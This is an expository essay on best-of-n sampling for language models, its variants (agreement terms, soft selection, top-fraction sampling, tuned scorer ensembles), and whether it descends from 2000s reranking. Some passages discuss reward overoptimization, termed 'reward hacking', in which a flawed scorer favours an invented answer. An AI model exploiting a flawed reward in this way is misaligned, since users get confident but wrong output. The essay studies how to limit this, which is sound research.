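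| BLEU on test sets, % | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29.5 | 29.0 | 28.2 |
| With agreement on sequences of up to four words | 30.1 | 30.1 | 28.6 |
| With agreement on length as well | 30.9 | 30.6 | 29.3 |

Agreement on single words alone did not help on any of these sets, and more than half of the gain in 2003 and 2005 came from length. Still, the new features used no data beyond the baseline's own list. In one case, reranking corrected "claimed the attack" in the baseline's output to "claimed responsibility for the attack".

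### Adding agreement to the reward

Minimum Bayes risk selection is easier with random draws because probable answers come up more often, so the program can give each of the n draws a weight of 1/n and needs no probabilities. A majority vote on final answers is the special case of this method in which two answers count as either the same or different.

Jinnai and colleagues added such a term to the reward. Their rule returns the answer with the highest value of

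r(x, y) + (β/n) · Σ U(y, y′), where the sum runs over all n draws y′

U measures how similar two answers are in meaning. A separate language model turns each answer into a vector, and U is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The method is plain best-of-n sampling when β = 0 and pure minimum Bayes risk selection when β is very large.

In the wine stain example, suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and C has a similarity of 0.3 to both. With many draws, the average similarity is 0.95 for A, 0.93 for B and 0.31 for C. B then beats C when β is above 2.4. Splitting the answers into many wordings hardly changes this, because different wordings of the same advice remain similar.

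The average similarity in the added term is exactly the negative of a Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, with each part weighted by how far it moves. A program that always returns y has all its probability at y, so the only way to match the draws is to move a share of 1/n to each of them. With −U as the weight, the total is minus the average similarity, so a higher average similarity means a smaller distance from the model's ordinary answers.

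Jinnai and colleagues checked this on 128 answers to each of 1,000 requests. Answers farther from the centre of the others tended to have lower average similarity (correlations from −0.57 to −0.85 in the main analysis). Log-probability hardly varied with this distance (correlations below 0.1), which is consistent with its poor results as a penalty.

They then tested the rule with two language models and three reward models, using a more accurate reward model as the judge. In most settings, it did better than both plain best-of-n sampling and agreement alone. The benefit was largest when the scorer's ratings matched the judge's poorly. When the two were closely related, or when the scorer was trained on 4,000 comparisons without label noise, the extra term helped little or not at all. No people rated the answers, so it is uncertain how much users would benefit.

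Computing the similarities takes little time. Their number grows with the square of n, but for 128 answers they took 2 seconds to compute, compared with 134 seconds to generate the answers. Choosing β is harder. The chosen value ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the reward model and the kind of request. Choosing it takes a set of requests whose answers a better judge can score, but ten requests were enough to beat plain best-of-n sampling.

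### Choosing at random among high-scoring answers

*Soft best-of-n sampling* makes the selection itself less strict. The program draws n answers and returns answer yᵢ with probability

e^(r(yᵢ)/λ) / Σ e^(r(yⱼ)/λ), where the sum runs over all n draws

A very small λ gives plain best-of-n sampling, and a very large one gives a random answer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* includes a proof that, as n grows, the returned answers approach the KL-regularised solution q with β = λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the remaining KL divergence is at most

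(1/n) · sinh²(1/(2λ))

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2. For λ = 0.5, 139 draws guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats. For λ = 0.1, which selects much more strictly, the same guarantee takes about 550,000 draws.

This guarantee covers the scorer's reward, not true quality. In the example, soft best-of-n sampling with λ = 1 and a long list still returns the invented study 5.6% of the time. That is far better than returning it nearly always, but the program also returns the less useful A almost as often as B.

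Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a simpler random choice. The program ranks n answers by reward and returns one at random from the top n/M, rounded up. With M = 10, it picks the best of 10 answers, but from 1,000 answers it picks any of the top 100. Longer lists therefore do not make the selection stricter. The table shows what each rule returns in the example when the list is very long:

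| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Highest reward + log-probability (β = 1) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-n sampling (λ = 1) | 45.6% | 48.8% | 5.6% |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 0% | 90% | 10% |

C makes up 1% of all draws, so it makes up 10% of the top tenth, however long the list is. In general, the rule can multiply an answer's probability by at most about M, while plain best-of-n sampling can multiply it by up to n.

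Sriraman and Block use this limit in their proof. They measure quality by win rate, the probability that people would prefer the returned answer to a random one from the same model, with a tie counting as half. Let ε be the share of random pairs that the scorer puts in the wrong order. Compared with any other way of producing answers, the rule's win rate falls short by at most a constant times

E_M + M · ε + 1/n

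E_M is the part of the other method's probability that exceeds M times the language model's own, so it is large if the other method often gives answers that the model rarely writes. The corresponding limit for plain best-of-n sampling has n · ε times a logarithm in place of M · ε. With ε = 0.02 and n = 1,000, n · ε is 20, which is not a useful limit because a win rate can't exceed 1. With the same ε and M = 10, M · ε is 0.2 for any n.

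Sriraman and Block describe this as provably eliminating reward hacking, their term for overoptimization, and they proved that the worst possible shortfall does not grow with n. They also showed that plain best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n is already within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable win rate, so the new rule's practical advantage is mainly protection against lists that are too long. A developer also has to choose M, which takes much the same knowledge of the scorer's errors as choosing n. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n sampling to remain dominant where this protection isn't needed.

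Win rate also reflects only how often answers lose comparisons, not how bad they are. A dangerous answer lowers it no more than a harmless one that loses every comparison, so if 1% of the returned answers are dangerous, they lower the win rate by at most 1 point.

### Several scorers with tuned weights

Wang and colleagues return to something very close to the reranker of the 2000s. Their program scores each sampled answer by a weighted sum,

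(ω₁ − 1) log p₁(y) + ω₂ s₂(y) + … + ωₘ sₘ(y)

where p₁ is the language model that wrote the answer. The other scores come from reward models or from further language models, which contribute their own log-probabilities. The −1 is the correction for random draws explained above. The program then picks an answer at random as in soft best-of-n sampling, with the same kind of guarantee, or simply takes the highest total. The weights come from a small set of requests for which the developer can check every answer.

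Wang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, with four small language models. One model wrote up to 200 solutions per problem, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token, which avoids a bias towards short solutions. They set the weights on 200 problems and tested them on the other 1,119. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over lists of 20 to 200 solutions.

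| Model that wrote the solutions | One random solution | Best result without tuned weights | Highest total with tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The middle column shows the best of several results from plain best-of-n sampling, using either one model's score or the unweighted sum of all four. Tuning the weights added 1.4 to 3.4 points for the three weaker models and nothing for Phi, the strongest. Phi received the largest weight in every case. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using a stronger model to score a weaker one's candidates, and a developer who can run the stronger model could generate the solution with it instead.

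Tuned weights protect against a bad scorer. In a test with multiple-choice science questions, Wang and colleagues paired a model that reads images with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could set. As the scorer got worse, tuning shifted weight to the model's own probabilities. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the level of random guessing, the scorer's weight became negative, because its top-ranked answer was then less likely to be correct than a random pick. Tuning requires a set of checked answers, and every scorer has to process every candidate.

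More scorers help only if they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues show this for a choice between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose that each of m scorers rates the right answer higher by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of σ, and that any two scorers' ratings have correlation η. If the ratings are normally distributed, the average of all m picks the right answer with probability

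Φ(√(m / (σ² · (1 + η(m − 1)))))

where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2, one scorer is right 69% of the time. Ten independent scorers are right 94% of the time, but ten with a correlation of 0.5 reach only 75%, and no number of further scorers would bring them above 76%. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons are likely to be correlated in this way. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that ensembles of reward models mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

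### Errors that most candidates share

Agreement among candidates has the same weakness. The candidate closest to all the others tends to avoid most mistakes when each candidate has different ones, but it has any mistake that most candidates share. In the example about Monday, the rule returns "nine" even if the speaker said "five", because the recogniser gave more probability to candidates with "nine". A longer list from the same system does not help, since it only estimates the system's probabilities more precisely. The baseline's log-probability does not help either, because the baseline gives high probability to the mistakes that are common among its candidates.

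Using one β for all requests is therefore risky. Suppose 90% of a language model's solutions to a hard problem reach the same wrong result and the other 10% are right. The reward model correctly gives 2 points to the right solutions and 1 point to the wrong ones. Two solutions with the same result have a similarity of 1, and two with different results have a similarity of 0.5, because they describe the same problem. The average similarity is then 0.55 for a right solution and 0.95 for a wrong one. With β = 3, a right solution scores 2 + 1.65 = 3.65 and a wrong one scores 1 + 2.85 = 3.85, so the program returns a wrong one. In the wine stain example, the same β kept the invented study from winning.

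In both cases, the program has a large group of similar answers and a rare one with a higher reward. Only a more accurate scorer, or candidates from a system that makes different mistakes, can show whether the rare answer is wrong or correct. Pooling systems supplies such candidates, which may be why combining three Czech recognisers gained much more than choosing by agreement usually does with one.

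## Whether best-of-n descends from reranking

Calling reranking a precursor of best-of-n sampling may mean that the same decision rule was in use earlier, that the later researchers knew the earlier work and built on it, or that the earlier findings gave reason to expect the later ones. Dates and definitions are enough to settle whether the rule came earlier. Showing influence requires some evidence that the later researchers knew of the earlier work or borrowed from it. Whether the earlier findings gave reason to expect the later ones doesn't depend on what the later researchers had read.

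### The same rule at an earlier date

Discriminative reranking and best-of-n sampling both return the candidate that a separately trained scorer rates highest, and reranking came about twenty years earlier. The case for crediting reranking with the idea rests on these two facts. A critic therefore has to argue that the methods only look alike, on the grounds that best-of-n sampling needs random draws and a scorer trained on human preferences.

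Two systems from 2020 and 2021 make that hard to maintain, since each mixes features of both methods. Nichols, Gao and Gomez (2020), in *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models*, describe a program that writes a story together with a person, one sentence at a time. GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, draws several random continuations, and a second copy of GPT-2 with a single number as its output picks one. They call this "sample-and-rank". (Google's chatbot Meena had used the same name earlier that year for a version without a trained scorer, which returned the reply that the language model itself rated most probable.)

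The story ranker learned from both human choices and reference texts. People chose the best of ten continuations at ten points in each of 2,000 stories. The reference texts were finished stories, in which the real next sentence counted as the best candidate and nine sentences from later in the same story counted as wrong. Ranking raised the share of continuations that readers found acceptable from 40% to 62%, although the ranker picked the same continuation as the person only 23% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

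The other system, described in *Generate & Rank* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2021), solves mathematical word problems by writing an arithmetic expression such as 25 × 12 / 20. (Jianhao Shen, the lead author, is not the Libin Shen who reranked translations in 2004.) A neural network searches for the ten most probable expressions, which form an n-best list in the old sense. A ranker that shares most of the network's weights, trained on whether each expression gives the right number, then picks one. Accuracy on a set of Chinese problems rose from 80.8% to 85.4%. About 2 points of this came from choosing among candidates, and the rest came from training the network to generate and rank at the same time.

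Later in 2021, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues) used best-of-n sampling in its now familiar form, with a language model that searches the web before answering a question.

| | Candidates | What the scorer learned from | Name for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerankers, 2000–2005 | The most probable outputs | Reference texts | Reranking |
| Nichols and colleagues | Random draws | Finished stories and people's choices among ten | Sample-and-rank |
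| Stiennon and colleagues | Up to 2,048 random draws | People's choices between two | Best-of-N, rejection sampling |
| Shen and colleagues (2021) | The ten most probable outputs | Whether the result is right | Generate and rank |
| Cobbe and colleagues | Usually 100 random draws | Whether the final answer is right | Verification |
| Nakano and colleagues | 4, 16 or 64 random draws | People's choices between two | Rejection sampling, best-of-n |

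In this table, the source of the candidates and the source of the training signal vary independently, and no row marks where one method ends and another begins. The claim that reranking came first is therefore safe but weak. The rule of picking the top-scoring candidate is so simple that the rerankers of 2000 were not the first to use it either. Ostendorf and colleagues had already done so in 1991, using a tuned sum of scores.

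### What the later papers cite

Influence is harder to establish because it requires showing that the later researchers knew the reranking literature and took something from it, such as an algorithm, a warning or an experimental design. The next table covers the full reference lists of four OpenAI papers that did much to establish best-of-n sampling, with each cited work judged by its title.

| | Papers cited on choosing among generated candidates | Nearest related work cited |
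|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | None on speech or translation | Learning to rank search results |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | None on speech or translation | Stiennon and colleagues; question answering with retrieved documents |
| Cobbe and colleagues, 2021 | Nichols and colleagues (2020); Shen and colleagues (2021) | Other work on mathematical word problems |
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | None on speech or translation | Stiennon and colleagues; Nakano and colleagues; work on Goodhart's law |

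Two papers come close to citing earlier work on reranking. Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2004 paper co-written by Och, who led the translation reranking workshop, but that paper is about measuring translation quality. They also cite a 1977 report on speech understanding, but as a source for beam search, a method that builds an output step by step and keeps only the best partial versions. Gao and colleagues come closest, because they introduce best-of-n sampling as "also known as rejection sampling or reranking". They therefore knew the older name, but they cite no reranking paper for it.

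Of the four, only Cobbe and colleagues discuss earlier systems that select among a language model's outputs. They credit the storytelling program with the sample-and-rank approach and describe the work on arithmetic expressions as concurrent and closely related. They say their own system differs because it produces solutions in ordinary language, improves faster with more data, and uses separate networks for writing and judging. They therefore document a line of descent from storytelling to mathematics, but it goes back only one year.

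Someone on these teams very probably knew that translation systems rerank their outputs, even though the lists might suggest otherwise. The four papers are not independent evidence, because they come from one company and share authors. Jacob Hilton and John Schulman worked on three of them. The lists also omit work that the researchers certainly knew. Nakano and colleagues do not cite the paper by Cobbe and colleagues on choosing the best of 100 solutions, which had appeared about two months earlier, although six people worked on both papers. The absence of a translation paper from 2004 is therefore weak evidence that they didn't know about reranking. Another of Cobbe's co-authors, Łukasz Kaiser, had helped to invent the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, in a 2017 paper that tested it mainly on translation.

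But the design of Cobbe and colleagues' experiments gives little sign that they built on reranking. Roark and colleagues' speech reranker brought no gain until they split the training data 28 ways, so that the lattice for each utterance came from a language model that had not been trained on that utterance. Cobbe and colleagues trained their solution-writing model on a set of problems, then used its solutions to the same problems to train the verifier. They did limit the solution-writing model's training to two passes, but their reason was that more passes made its solutions less varied and lowered the chance that at least one of 100 was correct. Researchers working from the speech literature would probably have split the problems, or at least explained why they didn't need to.

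### Indirect routes

Work on both reranking and reward modelling has also drawn on research on learning to rank. Stiennon and colleagues credit this research with developing their approach to reward modelling. Researchers in that field trained programs to order search results, using either explicit relevance judgements or records of which links people clicked. Collins and Koo adapted their boosting method for parse trees from a 1998 algorithm for general ranking problems. This shared background helps explain why the training losses are so alike, and it suggests that the reward model shares an origin with the reranker rather than descending from it.

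Sample-and-rank may also have reached OpenAI through personal contact. A Leo Gao co-wrote the storytelling paper, Cobbe and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues both thank a Leo Gao, and the first author of the 2022 paper on overoptimization has the same name. If this is one person, he brought direct experience of sample-and-rank to OpenAI, but that experience came from work on storytelling. Nichols and colleagues present their ranker as a compromise between searching all possible sentences and sampling just one. They mention machine translation as a field that uses beam search, which they rejected because it tends to produce repetitive stories.

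In translation, however, best-of-n sampling does descend from the n-best rerankers. Researchers there never stopped reranking, but changed the candidates and the scorer in a series of small steps. They kept using n-best lists after neural networks replaced phrase-based systems in the mid-2010s. Edinburgh University's entry in a 2016 translation contest, for example, reranked its candidates with networks that generated the sentence from right to left. In 2021, the year of the verifier and WebGPT, Lee, Auli and Ranzato trained a large Transformer to rerank neural translations. Their paper's title adds only the word "neural" to the title of Shen, Sarkar and Och's 2004 paper. In 2025, Tan and colleagues still used "reranking" for choosing among translations sampled at random from a language model.

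Collins and Koo wrote in 2005 that their method should suit speech recognition, machine translation and natural language generation. In 2021, Shen and colleagues said they would try generating and ranking on summarization and translation in future, although a different Shen had already reranked translations in 2004. No title in the 2021 paper's reference list is about reranking. This is stronger evidence than the OpenAI reference lists that the later work did not draw on reranking research, since a team that knew the earlier translation work would probably not have presented translation as a new application.

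Welleck and colleagues classify best-of-n sampling as a form of reranking in a survey that aims to unite traditional language processing, research on large language models and the engineering of fast systems. They note that these communities have different motivations and terms, and suggest that people who design new methods may benefit from learning the history. They group the two methods because both generate complete candidates and pick one by score. This similarity supports the claim that reranking came first, but it isn't evidence that reranking influenced best-of-n sampling, because two methods can belong in the same class without either coming from the other.

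### The case for independent rediscovery

OpenAI's researchers came to best-of-n sampling in 2020 because nobody could write down a formula for a good summary, whereas researchers who used reranking in 2000 were dealing with the difficulty of search. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons to guide reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days for their larger language model, but once they had the reward model, they could choose the best of several summaries without training the language model further.

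They presented this as a way to compare measures of quality, not as a way to produce summaries for users. Most of their discussion of it is in an appendix, where they call it an "(inefficient) optimization technique". For each measure, they picked the summary it scored highest out of N and asked people how good the chosen summaries were. One advantage was that the choice depends only on the order of the scores, so measures with very different scales can be compared fairly.

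A year later, Nakano and colleagues tried best-of-n sampling as an alternative to reinforcement learning with the same reward model, and it worked better. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the original model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for an answer from the model trained by reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods helped little. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-n sampling worked better, including the extra computation and the chance to visit many more websites and judge afterwards what they contained. They made best-of-n sampling their main method because of this result and did not appeal to any precedent.

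The name "rejection sampling" also suggests that best-of-n sampling came from outside speech recognition and machine translation. In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing from one distribution and randomly discarding some draws so that the rest follow another. Best-of-n sampling does not do this, but people who think of a language model as a distribution to sample from might well borrow the term. Someone who started from n-best lists would more naturally have called it "reranking".

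Best-of-n sampling is simple enough to reinvent easily, which is often the main argument for rediscovery, but a simple idea is also easy to pick up from colleagues or lectures and use later without remembering the source. The reference lists would look the same in either case. It is clearer that, outside translation, the early papers on best-of-n sampling show no sign of having taken a particular algorithm or result from the reranking literature, even if some of their authors knew the general idea.

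### Whether the earlier findings predicted the later ones

A finding can be useful for predicting a later result even if nobody used it, provided that it was published first, its cause is also present in the new setting, and the later result agrees with it. The findings about training lists are a good test because they concern details that people are unlikely to copy by accident.

The speech experiments suggested that a scorer has to learn from the mistakes its own baseline system makes. Shen and colleagues found the same in 2021. When they trained the ranker on expressions picked at random from the training data, accuracy was 75.2%, well below the 80.8% of a system with no ranker. Training it on the network's own expressions gave 84.2%. Adding altered versions of the correct expressions and making a fresh set of candidates after every pass over the data raised accuracy to 85.4%. With a fixed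 set, it was 83.1%. The researchers suspected that the ranker memorised the old mistakes, which no longer matched what the improving network produced. Roark and colleagues had attributed the smaller gains on later versions of their recogniser to a similar mismatch.

Reward-model developers also began training on selected answers, as the perceptron does automatically. Stiennon and colleagues' training comparisons included summaries that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of 8, 64 or 512. Nakano and colleagues collected many of their comparisons from best-of-n answers and thought this may have made their reward model harder to overoptimize by best-of-n sampling. They also trained the language model and the reward model on separate sets of questions, which serves the same purpose as the 28-way split.

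The same speech result, however, would have been a poor guide to the verifier. Applied directly, it implied that a scorer would gain little from solutions to problems on which the solution-writing model had already been trained. Yet with the full training set, the verifier helped about as much as using a language model 30 times larger. The likely reason is that the neural network still made many mistakes on its training problems after two passes over them, whereas an n-gram model stores the word sequences of every transcript it has counted.

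Stiennon and colleagues also picked the best of up to 2,048 summaries by ROUGE, which, much like BLEU, measures word overlap with a human-written reference. In reranking terms, this is an oracle choice. Quality, as judged by people, peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models. They note that summarization researchers had reported in 2017 that a higher ROUGE score does not always mean a better summary.

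The split-reference oracle of Och and colleagues gave reason to expect part of this. Its gains were much smaller than the ordinary oracle's but still grew with every increase in list length. Longer lists could therefore be expected to help less than the ordinary oracle score suggested, but there was no reason to expect them to make the output worse.
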